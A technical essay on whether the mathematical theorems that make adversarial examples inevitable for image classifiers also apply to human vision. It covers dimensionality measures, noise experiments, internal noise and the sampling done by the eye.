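Two measures summarise how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is spread equally over 3,072 directions. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are nearly equal in many dimensions. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows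 exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their values for networks as lower bounds.

Salvatore and colleagues applied both measures to CIFAR-10. For a network with 94.8% accuracy and no resistance to attack, the network's set for a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072 and a neighbour estimate of at least 500. For the natural photographs in a class, the figures were about 10 and 20. The gap was wider for larger pictures with 150,528 values: a standard network's set had a participation ratio above 130,000, while the photographs in a class had one of about 20. They also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a written description. Its set for a string of meaningless letters was about as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

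Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set of images the network accepts as cats fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it, including photographs of dogs. They illustrate this with a model in which the set is an ellipsoid with a chosen number of dimensions. As that number rises from a few to all 3,072, the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. The average squared distance between two random pictures is 512.

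They then compared 18 networks that differed in how well they resisted changes of up to 8 levels per value. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random static lay further from those sets. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. In a network that withstood attacks on 71% of the pictures, a few classes had ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples from those classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. In a network that withstood attacks on 43%, the ratios were about 1,400 to 3,000 and the samples were unrecognisable.

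Salvatore and colleagues associate large sets with fragility, whereas the cube theorem gives a weaker guarantee of adversarial examples when the accepted set is large. The two arguments differ because they concern different attacks. A large cat region makes it harder to push a cat photograph out of "cat" and easier to push a dog photograph into it. A person can leave most of the cube unlabelled, but a network that must give one of ten labels to every picture has to divide up the whole cube, so its regions can all be large and still lie close to every photograph.

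Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a trend in the opposite direction in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* They started from a photograph of another class, allowed changes only within a random flat slice of image space, and looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions in which they could reach 50% confidence in the target label. Two flat surfaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072. A 50-dimensional slice that reliably meets the set of images with at least that confidence therefore implies that the set has about 3,022 dimensions. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

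Fort and colleagues found that, across many networks, those with higher-dimensional sets tended to resist random noise and other corruptions better. Resisting random noise is different from resisting computed attacks, and the 2026 comparison included networks trained specifically against such attacks. But because the two results disagree, the dimension of a set does not by itself show whether an observer is robust.

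### Photographs are not the human accepted set

Salvatore and colleagues sampled from all the pictures the network accepts as a cat, but for people they used only photographs from a dataset. Nobody asked a person which other pictures would also pass as a cat. The photographs a network classifies correctly are part of its accepted set too, and they have about 10 or 20 dimensions, just as they do for a person. The figures therefore compare everything a network would accept with photographs alone.

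If noise too faint to see doesn't change a person's answer, the set of images they accept as a cat includes every image close enough to a given cat photograph. In the strict mathematical sense, that set therefore has as many dimensions as the space of all images. The same is true of any network whose confidence varies continuously, including the most robust of the 18. Any difference between the human and network sets must therefore be in their volume and shape.

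The participation ratio partly avoids this problem because it weights each direction by its variance, so faint noise hardly affects it. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has a ratio of 10 and its values have a standard deviation of a quarter of their range. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to every value raises the ratio only to about 13. But if the contrast is first cut to 20%, as in the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, the same noise raises it to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. Experiments would need to test whether people can recognise such small pictures in that much noise. If they can, the human baseline of 10 is too low by a factor of more than 20.

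The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension depends on how the samples are drawn. Adding faint noise once to each photograph hardly changes the estimate, because each image's nearest neighbour still comes from a different photograph. If the sample contains many noisy copies of each photograph, a copy's nearest neighbours are other copies of the same photograph, so the estimate reflects the dimension of the noise.

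The machine side has a sampling problem too, because the starting pictures are static, which already has nearly the highest possible participation ratio. By the formula, a million pictures of pure static with 3,072 values each would score about 3,063, so the fragile network's score of about 3,060 is almost what its starting pictures would have scored unchanged. The experiment does show how small a change turned static into a confident "cat". Robust networks require longer climbs, which replace more of the static with patterns the network responds to. Some of the relation between robustness and dimension could therefore come from the method.

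The 90% threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the sampled sets leave out many of the photographs these networks recognise. For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity score of 0.6, although natural photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". The samples come from the pictures each network scores highest, which may be a small and unusual part of those it would classify as cats.

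Neither measure gives the volume of a set, which the theorem needs to determine a. A set can have a high participation ratio, lie close to almost every picture and still have almost no volume. One example is the thin slab of pictures whose average value is within a billionth of one half. Random static is typically only about 0.3 away from this slab, and samples from the slab vary almost equally in nearly every direction. Making the slab thinner can shrink its volume to any desired size while barely changing its distance from the static.

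Distance captures the difference that Salvatore and colleagues have in mind better than dimension does. In their ellipsoid model, a set with about 20 dimensions lies about 22 from a random picture, while the maximum distance between any two pictures is 55. If a person accepted every picture within 5.5 of such a set (the typical length of noise with σ = 0.1), the accepted set would have all 3,072 dimensions but would still be about 17 from a random picture. The most fragile networks in the comparison confidently labelled pictures at a small fraction of that distance from a random picture. No one has measured this distance for a person, which would require starting from a random picture and searching for the nearest one that the person calls a cat.

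## Human errors in noisy images

The theorems that use the error-region definition cover only observers who make mistakes, so applying them to people requires deciding what counts as a human mistake.

### What counts as a mistake

Suppose someone glimpses a dim photograph of a wolf and answers "dog". If the right label is whatever this viewer says, every answer the viewer gives is correct, including this one, and the error region is empty. Bounds like that of Gilmer and colleagues then guarantee nothing, and only the label-change theorems still apply.

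If the correct label for an image is the one most viewers give, a single viewer can be wrong but the majority can't. If an alteration led every viewer to give the same new label, that label would become the correct one, and none of them would count as wrong.

*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) scored people against the dataset's labels and found that recent networks beat people overall, although people did better on the easy pictures. Measured this way, people have a larger error region than the networks. Part of the difference may come from labeling conventions, since the networks had trained on thousands of labels from the same source.

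Errors can also be judged against the answer that the same person would give with more time. The experiments in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* showed each photograph for only 200 milliseconds and then covered it with a patterned mask. A viewer who answers "dog" has made a mistake if a longer look would change the answer to "wolf". By this standard, the theorems cover the hurried viewer but not the same viewer with unlimited time, whose error region is again empty.

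In the everyday sense, a judgement about a picture is wrong if it does not match what was in front of the camera. By this standard everyone can be wrong at once, and the error-region theorems apply in full. For some judgements, the correct answer can be measured with an instrument. White and Burge (2024), in *Sources of uncertainty in human stereo-depth perception in natural images and scenes*, asked people to compare the depth of small patches of natural scenes, and computed the correct answers from laser measurements of distance at every pixel. No instrument measures what an object is called, but the photographer usually knows what the object was. If the picture is altered, someone still has to decide whether the true label has changed.

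### One photograph and its noisy versions

Nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs, but an experimenter who adds noise to a photograph knows how likely each result is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this to apply a concentration bound to real pictures. The paper took one photograph at a time, together with all the versions of it that Gaussian noise can produce, and assumed that the noise never changes the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, the errors are then all the noisy versions that the observer would not call a cat.

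Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, and μ the share of noisy versions that the observer gets wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the share of noisy versions that lie within a Euclidean distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

If μ is below one half, this reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is positive because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative. The distance equals this value when the errors fill one side of a flat border. Errors of any other shape with the same total probability lie closer.

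If an observer gets 1% of the noisy versions of a picture wrong, at least half of the versions lie within 2.33σ of an error, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. A grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so the noise typically moves it a distance of σ√50,176 = 224σ. For half of the noisy versions, a well-chosen change about 1% as long as the noise is therefore enough to cause an error. A change of 4.65σ, about 2% of the length of the noise, is enough for 99% of them.

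| Share of noisy versions the observer gets wrong | Half lie this close to an error | As a share of the length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67σ | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 2.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 2.7% |

Reducing the error rate from one in four to one in a billion moves the nearest error only nine times further away. The guarantee that an error lies nearby may therefore be only a few times weaker for a person who copes with noise far better than a machine does.

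The guarantee covers only the noisy versions of the photograph. Suppose an observer says "cat" to every picture within 225.6σ of the clean photograph and to nothing else. Noise takes the picture beyond that distance about 1% of the time. Half of the noisy versions lie within 1.65σ of an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean photograph is more than 200σ from one. Such an observer could be very easy to fool on noisy pictures even though it is almost impossible to fool on clean ones.

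For a linear classifier, by contrast, the clean photograph lies at the same distance from the border as a typical noisy version. Ford and colleagues tested whether networks behave the same way. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy versions, then searched for the error nearest to the clean picture. Most of the distances were close to what a flat border would give. The largest departure came from a network trained on attacked pictures, whose errors lay farther away. They also searched around noisy pictures, where the distances for the five networks they examined were already close to the limit set by the inequality.

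This would be hard to repeat with a person, because the experimenter would have to show one photograph under thousands of different noise patterns, and the viewer would know the answer after a few dozen.

### How often people are wrong in noise

Published experiments use many photographs and show each one once. In the noise experiment in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, five students sorted photographs into 16 categories, with 160 photographs per person at each of eight noise levels. At a noise width of 0.1, human accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while the accuracy of three networks fell from 90% to 44%, from 82% to 34% and from 70% to 19%.

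The noise in this experiment shifted each pixel by a random amount of up to w in either direction, with a uniform rather than Gaussian distribution. Shafahi and colleagues' argument for the cube still applies because the possible noise patterns fill a small cube around the photograph, but 0.80w replaces σ in the bound on the distance.

People got 19.5% of the photographs wrong without noise, perhaps because the photographs were hard or the glimpses too short, so it would be a mistake to insert the 25% error rate directly. If they would always get those photographs wrong, the noise caused errors on about 6.7% of the rest. If these errors were spread evenly over the remaining photographs and depended on the noise pattern, half of the noisy versions would lie within 0.12 of an error. That distance is less than 1% of the length of the noise, or about a seventh of one grey level per pixel when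 spread over the whole image.

The errors might not be spread evenly across photographs. At the opposite extreme, the noise makes some photographs completely unrecognisable and has no effect on the others, so each photograph has an error rate of either 0 or 100%. The inequality then gives no distance for the ones that people always get right. This holds only if their error rate is exactly zero. With an error rate of one in a billion, half of the noisy versions of a photograph would still lie within 0.48 of an error, which is about half a grey level per pixel.

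*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports that networks trained on photographs with one kind of noise recognised photographs with that noise better than people did. The noise therefore leaves enough information to identify objects that people miss, which supports the assumption that it does not change the correct label. People cope better with unfamiliar noise. A network trained on pictures with randomly scattered black and white pixels did no better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise, although the two kinds look much alike to people.

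### The best possible observer also has errors nearby

Images that an observer gets wrong can lie very close to almost every noisy picture even when the observer has no defect, as a simple task shows. An experimenter picks one of two pictures, A or B, at random, adds Gaussian noise and shows the result to an observer who knows both pictures exactly. The observer has to say which one the experimenter picked.

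A noisy picture x that started as A has a probability density proportional to exp(−|x − A|²/(2σ²)), where |x − A| is the Euclidean distance between x and A. The same formula holds for B, so the best strategy is to choose whichever of A and B is closer to x. An ideal observer using this strategy has a flat border between the two choices, halfway between A and B and perpendicular to the line that joins them.

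Call the distance between the two pictures D. The ideal observer gets a noisy version of A wrong when the noise pushes it at least D/2 towards B, which happens with probability

μ = Φ(−D/(2σ)).

Putting this μ into the inequality gives −σΦ⁻¹(μ) = D/2. A typical noisy version of A lies that far from the border, so the ideal observer meets the bound exactly. The shortest change that moves the clean picture A to the border is (B − A)/2, half the difference between the pictures. Adding it turns A into an even blend of A and B, for which neither answer is better.

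No other strategy can keep the typical noisy versions of both pictures more than D/2 from an error. An observer who answers "A" more readily moves errors farther from the noisy versions of A but closer to those of B.

Meeting the bound is not a sign of good vision either. If the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time, a linear observer whose weights point 60° away from the difference between A and B is wrong 12% of the time, and its border is only half as far away as the ideal observer's. Because its border is also flat, this observer still meets the bound exactly. It differs from the ideal observer in its error rate and in the change that fools it, which follows its own weights. Only a quarter of that change's squared length lies along the real difference between the pictures, and the rest is irrelevant to the task. Such a change would be a better example of a human weakness than a half-blend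 of two photographs.

Ordinary recognition is much harder than the two-picture task. In noise of σ = 0.1, the ideal observer makes 1% errors on two grey pictures of 224 by 224 pixels that differ by only about half a grey level per pixel. Two ordinary photographs differ far more. If they differed by 30% of the black-to-white range at a typical pixel, the noise would need a standard deviation of 14 times the full range to cause 1% errors. People make mistakes in much weaker noise partly because they don't know which photograph to expect. An ideal observer for telling any cat from any dog would need the full distribution of cat and dog photographs, which nobody has.

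### Answers that change on a second showing

The inequality applies to an error region, the set of pictures that an observer gets wrong, but a person may call a noisy picture a cat now and a dog a minute later. It covers only errors that depend on the picture and therefore tend to recur when the picture is shown again. A viewer who recognises everything perfectly but presses the wrong button at random on 1% of trials has a measured error rate of 1% and no error region, so the inequality guarantees nothing about that viewer's errors.

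Vision scientists separate recurring errors from accidental ones by showing the same pictures twice. In the experiments in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, the second 50 trials of a 100-trial block repeated the first 50 in shuffled order, so any change of answer had to come from inside the viewer. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* uses the same logic and, as its title indicates, links internal noise to the timing of a brain rhythm.

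*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes the usual model for such data. Each picture contributes a fixed number, and the viewer's internal noise adds a new random number at each showing. The viewer's answer is correct if the sum is positive and wrong if it is negative. Researchers express internal noise as the spread of the random numbers divided by the spread of the fixed ones. They can estimate this ratio from the share of answers that are correct and the share that stay the same when a picture is shown again.

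When people work near the limit of what they can make out, the two spreads are roughly equal, according to *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*. That paper adapts the method to fish, because nobody had measured internal noise in the behaviour of any other species. If the spreads are equal and a viewer is right 75% of the time, the model has these consequences:

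- The viewer gives the same answer on both showings for 74% of the pictures.
- About 48% of the errors recur on the second showing. If errors had nothing to do with the picture, 25% would recur.
- About 17% of the pictures are ones that the viewer gets wrong more often than right.

The 17% are the error region to which the inequality applies. In Gaussian noise, at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within 0.95σ of this region, whatever its shape. Using the raw error rate of 25% would have given 0.67σ, because internal noise makes people look a little easier to fool than they are. But internal noise doesn't account for all the errors, so the region isn't empty, and every premise of an inevitability theorem holds when a person tries to make out a faint pattern in Gaussian noise. On a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the theorem guarantees that a change of about 0.4% of the length of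 the noise is enough to reach the error region from at least half of the noisy pictures.

The change has a modest effect. If the viewer's border is flat, a typical noisy picture starts with a 17% chance of a wrong answer. A change of 0.95σ brings it to the border, where the chance is 50%, and a change twice as long raises the chance to 83%. Internal noise also limits how well anyone can predict a viewer's answers. By the formula in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, no model of a viewer who repeats 74% of their answers would match more than 85% of them.

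Internal noise could protect people, depending on where it arises. If a person's internal noise acted like independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, that person would have the protection that randomized smoothing gives a program. Then, if they gave one answer nearly every time, no change that was small compared with the noise could make another answer more common. Some internal noise arises early, and *Noise in Cognition* gives the example of the number of photons that reach the retina, which varies randomly from moment to moment. But noise that enters after the brain has reduced the picture to a single number offers no such protection, because a small computed change to the picture may already have shifted that number a long way. Showing people the same picture repeatedly does not by itself reveal which kind of noise dominates.

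### How much error recurs with photographs

White and Burge used patches of natural scenes, which are closer to everyday vision than simple patterns in noise are. The patches were 32 by 32 pixels for each eye, and each of three viewers judged 10,000 pairs twice. As the patches became more natural, differences between the patches accounted for more of the errors and internal noise for less. The same patches also affected different viewers in very similar ways. Two of the three viewers were authors, and the task was to judge depth rather than name objects, but the result suggests that recurring errors matter more in natural scenes than in simple displays.

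There is similar evidence for object recognition, although it compares different people with one another. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures. If one observer is right with probability p and the other with probability q, they would agree by chance, both right or both wrong, on a share c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pictures. Their error consistency is

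κ = (observed agreement − c)/(1 − c),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement.

On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a standard network. If two observers are each right 75% of the time, a κ of 0.331 means that one gets wrong about half of the pictures the other gets wrong. At a κ of 0.068 the overlap is about 30%, and by chance it would be 25%.

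Shared errors can't come from internal noise, because the noise in one person's brain is independent of the noise in another's. If nobody learns from the first showing of an image, people in a group must, on average, repeat their own errors at least as often as they share each other's.

Not all of these recurring errors count toward the Gaussian inequality. If everyone mistakes a certain photograph of a wolf for a dog, whatever the added noise, the error recurs because of the photograph and doesn't show that there are errors near other photographs. The inequality applies only to errors that depend on the noise pattern and recur when the same pattern does. To measure them, an experimenter would have to show many noisy versions of one photograph and repeat each version, which none of these studies did. The inequality doesn't apply to ordinary photographs without added noise, for which Geirhos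 and colleagues report an accuracy of about 96%.

### Why surviving noise proves little

An observer who does well in noise may still be easy to fool, because random changes rarely cause the errors that computed ones do. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured this difference in neural networks. They searched for the smallest computed change to each picture that would fool a network. When they found one, they counted the picture as attackable and also tried 2,000 random changes up to several times as large. The table gives their results for test pictures, and its last two columns show the share of attackable pictures on which at least one random change fooled the network.

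| Pictures | Attackable by a computed change | Fooled by a random change, up to 5 times as long | Fooled by a random change, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50 network) | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |

The ImageNet pictures have the most values, 150,528 each, and random changes hardly ever succeeded on them. Sutton and colleagues prove why this should happen near a flat border. If a picture with n values lies at distance ε from the border, and the random change comes from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

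½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this probability is about one in ten million when the random changes are up to ten times the distance to the decision boundary.

The networks did worse than that, and 2,000 attempts fooled them on 41% of the attackable CIFAR-10 pictures. Perhaps the search often missed the nearest error, or the borders were not flat. If the nearest error were half as far away as the one the search found, the limit would rise to about one in a hundred, and some of the 2,000 attempts could easily succeed.

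The theorem is compatible with the bound that Ford and colleagues use. By the bound, an error rate of 1% in noise places errors within 2.33σ of the clean image. An error rate of one in a hundred million still allows errors within 5.6σ, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is about a tenth of the length of the noise. Testing the observer with a few thousand noisy pictures would almost certainly miss errors this rare.

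People have a lifetime of practice with rain, snow and poor light, which might have made them harder to fool. The evidence on whether similar training helps neural networks is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial changes. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random changes during training did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability and considerably lowered their accuracy.

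Experiments on people are also too small to rule out nearby errors. The five students saw 800 noisy photographs between them at each noise level. If they had made no mistakes on 800 noisy versions of a single photograph, their true error rate could still have been about 0.4%, and half of the versions would then be within 2.7σ of an error. The error rate would have to be below one in 10²³ for the typical noisy version to be safe against every change of length 10σ. On a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 10σ is less than 5% of the length of the noise.

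## What the eye passes on: optics, retina and foveated sampling

So far, every distance has been between two pictures on a screen, but the eye blurs a picture and samples it finely only at the fovea. This might weaken the theorems in two ways. They depend on a large number of dimensions, and the signal the eye sends to the brain may have far fewer than the picture on the screen. The eye may also remove the adversary's change before it reaches the brain.

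### Three ways to count dimensions

The dimension of visual input can mean the number of samples the eye takes, the number of independent signals among those samples, or the number of ways natural scenes vary.

By the usual textbook estimates, a human eye has roughly 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and about 5 million cones, which work in daylight and distinguish colours. Only about a million ganglion cells carry the results to the brain. The cones are most crowded at the centre of the fovea. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, give their spacing there as about 27 seconds of arc, or 133 cones per degree of visual angle. (The full moon is about half a degree wide.)

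The number of independent signals is smaller, because the optics of the eye remove fine detail before it reaches the receptors. Light spreads slightly as it passes through the pupil, which removes stripes finer than about 60 cycles per degree. Recording a striped pattern takes at least two samples per cycle, so stripes at that limit require 120 samples per degree, slightly fewer than the fovea takes. More cones, or pixels too small for the eye to separate, would add samples but no new information.

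Sampling density falls quickly away from the fovea. Covering the whole field of view at the density of the central fovea, about 20,000 cones per square degree, would take nearly 300 million cones, about 60 times as many as the eye has. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, put the area that people see in high fidelity at less than 1% of the visual field. By a common rule of thumb, the size of the smallest visible detail doubles by 2 degrees from the centre of gaze, triples by 4 degrees, and keeps growing linearly.

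This rule of thumb gives a rough count of the independent brightness values available in one glance. For a round display 20 degrees across, with pixels too small to limit what the viewer sees, the optics would pass about 3.6 million values if vision were equally sharp everywhere. Under the rule, about 270,000 remain. Applying the rule to the whole field of view gives around 700,000, which is the same order of magnitude as the number of ganglion cells.

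Reducing the number of values from 3.6 million to 270,000 changes the geometry little. For uniformly random pictures, the cube theorem guarantees that a Euclidean change of 1 is nearly always enough, whatever the number of values. The reduction raises that change from 0.05% to 0.2% of the cube's diameter. The eye would have to send only 100 numbers to the brain for it to reach 10%.

The third count, the degrees of freedom of natural scenes, does not depend on the eye. It is the number of features of a scene that can vary independently, such as the positions of objects and the direction of the light, and a better camera does not increase it. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues depends on this number because it assumes a generator with d independent inputs. The cube theorem depends on the number of samples and on how tightly the pictures cluster among all possible ones.

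### Why extra pixels alone change nothing

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, which adds samples but no degrees of freedom. With b = 4, a digit of 28 by 28 pixels goes from 784 values to 12,544.

The theorem compares the best robustness possible on the two sets. If every classifier of the small digits has adversarial examples within a distance ε of at least a share p of them, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has adversarial examples within bε of at least the same share, and the reverse also holds. The proof converts a classifier for either set into one for the other.

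1. Take any classifier of large digits. Put a step in front of it that enlarges a small digit, and the two together classify small digits. By assumption, changes of size ε fool this combination on a share p of the digits. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, which multiplies its Euclidean length by b. The large classifier therefore fails under changes of length bε.
2. Take any classifier of small digits. Put a step in front of it that averages each block into one pixel, and the two together classify large digits. Averaging reduces a change of length bε to one of length ε at most. If the combination fails under changes of length bε, the small classifier must fail under changes of length ε.

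A change of length bε to the large digit has the same root-mean-square size per pixel as a change of length ε to the small one, so the limit on robustness, measured that way, is the same for both digits. Consistent with this, the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained on attacked pictures withstood changes twice as long each time the digits' width doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest that measuring data in fewer dimensions could increase robustness, as long as this does not reduce accuracy or make the data cluster much more tightly. Shrinking the enlarged digits cannot raise the limit on robustness, because the extra pixels added no information, but it can help a particular classifier reach that limit.

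### Claims about networks and claims about every classifier

Networks often get easier to fool as pictures get larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) traces this to the way programmers set a network's weights before training. Consider a unit that multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight and adds the results. To keep the sum at a sensible size, programmers usually draw random weights with a typical size of 1/√d. Shifting every value by ε in the direction its weight favours then moves the sum by about ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is 55, and for one of 256 by 256 it is 443.

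Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with the same √d in almost every common network design at the start of training. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. Accuracy did not depend on picture size, but vulnerability still grew with √d. Training on attacked pictures weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. With photographs that were large to begin with, networks trained on attacked pictures did better on the originals than on shrunken copies, so the real detail helped them.

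They conclude that the pictures are not the cause, since higher resolution ought to make recognition easier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this using pictures with real detail at each resolution. They shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, keeping the content of each the same. At each width they trained 16 networks, combining four designs with four approaches to defence, one of which was no defence. The three collections were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated pictures that the network had to trace to the program that made them.

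The table shows how large a computed change had to be to succeed on 90% of the pictures that the most robust network had classified correctly. The middle columns convert the paper's mean squared errors into root-mean-square levels out of 256. The last column shows how much the Euclidean distance grew between the two widths. If the larger pictures had only repeated pixels, a classifier at its limit would have had the same root-mean-square level at both widths, and its Euclidean distance would have grown by a factor of 6.25.

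| Pictures | Change needed at 64 pixels | Change needed at 400 pixels | Growth in Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 1.6 times |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.7 times |
| Computer-generated | 2.2 levels | 0.45 levels | 1.3 times |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of networks causes this decline. The block-averaging step from the proof about digits helps narrow this down. A program could shrink a seed photograph from 256 to 64 pixels by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, then pass it to the network that did best on small pictures. Averaging never increases the root-mean-square size of a change, so fooling this program should take about 6.6 levels, whereas the best network trained directly on the 256-pixel photographs failed at 2.2. The program would lose some accuracy, and the small photographs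 were shrunk by a slightly different method. But a classifier about three times as robust seems possible at the higher resolution, so the networks probably cause the decline up to that width, and nothing suggests that every observer must share it.

To measure how tightly the pictures cluster, they also fitted a box around tens of thousands of pictures in each class, most of them flipped, rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies. They calculated the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. If the boxes are accurate, the cube theorem guarantees nothing for changes below 50% of the cube's diameter at the smaller width and 96% at the larger. The boxes are probably too small, because each class of seeds started from only 300 photographs. Still, the result agrees with the evidence from bit counts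 that, because of the density bound, the theorem guarantees nothing useful for photographs. The geometry therefore does not explain why the networks failed at changes of a level or two.

The paper contains one new theorem about every classifier of a certain kind, and it concerns attacks that aim for a particular label, such as making a cat pass as a truck. If every label covers at least a fixed share V of the cube, aiming for a chosen label adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance. With V = 1/1000 that is 1.5, which is negligible in a cube whose diameter is in the hundreds. A ten-class network may well meet this condition, but a person does not, because the pictures a person would call a truck fill a share of the cube that shrinks exponentially as pixels are added. Suppose that share is e^(−0.88n), the smallest compatible with recognising one picture under noise of σ = 0.1. The limit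 on the added distance is then about half the diameter, so the theorem no longer shows that causing a specific mistake takes little more change than causing any mistake.

### The eye and the brain as one classifier

Foveation doesn't exempt people from the theorems, even though the brain never classifies the picture on the screen directly. The eye turns a picture x into signals E(x), and the brain turns those into a label, B(E(x)). Together they assign a label to each picture, which is all that a theorem about any classifier requires of the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues rely on the same fact when they treat block-averaging followed by a classifier as a single classifier of large digits.

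Eye movements don't change this. The first glance determines where the second one lands, so the eyes' route depends on the picture, but that route is part of the rule that assigns an answer to each picture. Dai and Gifford's device, which stores a person's first answer to each picture, works without recording where the person looked.

The eye does change the shape of the regions. Two pictures that produce identical signals must get the same label. Each region therefore extends unchanged in every direction that the eye discards, and an attacker gains nothing by changing a picture in those directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, a 2023 paper on networks, studies a related restriction in which the size of the pictures stays fixed and the attacker can only make changes within a chosen subspace.

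Discarding directions can't make an observer more robust than a theorem allows. The classifier that answers "bright" or "dark" from the average pixel discards all but one of a million directions, yet on static it is only about as robust as the theorem allows. The one-pixel classifier discards equally many directions and is much less robust, since a Euclidean change of 0.5 or slightly more is always enough to reverse its answer. How far a classifier falls short of the limit depends on which directions it keeps and can't be determined from the number it discards.

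### A cell that averages a hundred pixels

Suppose a cell in the periphery responds to the average brightness of a block of 10 by 10 pixels, where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. Any change to the block consists of 100 numbers, one per pixel, and the cell reduces them to a single number, their average.

| Change to the block | Euclidean length | Change in the cell's response |
|---|---|---|
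| Checkerboard, each pixel up or down by 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random | 1 | about 0.01 |
| One pixel up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Every pixel up by 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The checkerboard does not change the response, although it is ten times as long as the uniform brightening, which passes at full strength. A change of length L moves the response by at most L/10, and only a uniform change moves it that much. Changes along 99 of the block's 100 independent directions have no effect on it.

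Suppose 10,000 such cells tile a picture of a million pixels, and the brain answers "bright" or "dark" from their overall average. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 0.001 makes a change of length 1, and every cell passes on the full 0.001. The answers therefore reverse exactly as often as they would for a viewer with perfect vision everywhere. The theorem's guarantee holds for the coarse viewer because averaging does not weaken the change it guarantees.

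Most real ganglion cells also subtract the light in the area around their centre, so they respond only weakly to a uniform brightening. They respond best to changes shaped like soft blobs about as wide as the area they pool. They therefore discard a different set of directions, but the argument stays the same.

What protection the periphery offers comes from averaging rather than from taking fewer samples. If the cell recorded only one of the 100 pixels, an attacker could move its response by 0.01 with a change of length 0.01, a tenth of what the averaging cell requires. An eye that sampled sparsely without pooling could therefore be fooled by a smaller Euclidean change, at least by an attacker who knew where it was looking.

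Averaging also changes the distribution. Each pixel of static is equally likely to be any shade from black to white, but the average of 100 pixels is nearly always close to mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Pictures that fill the pixel cube evenly therefore occupy a tiny part of the cube of possible cell responses. The upper bound on their density is 1 on the screen, but in the space of cell responses it is a number with more than 11,000 digits. The cube theorem therefore guarantees nothing about changes to the responses smaller than 91% of the diameter of their cube. On the screen, it guarantees that for any label covering at most half of the cube, a change of length 1 can alter the label of at least 99.3% of the static that has it. Both results hold for the same viewer and the same pictures, so the lack of a useful bound on the responses does not protect the viewer if a useful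 one holds on the screen.

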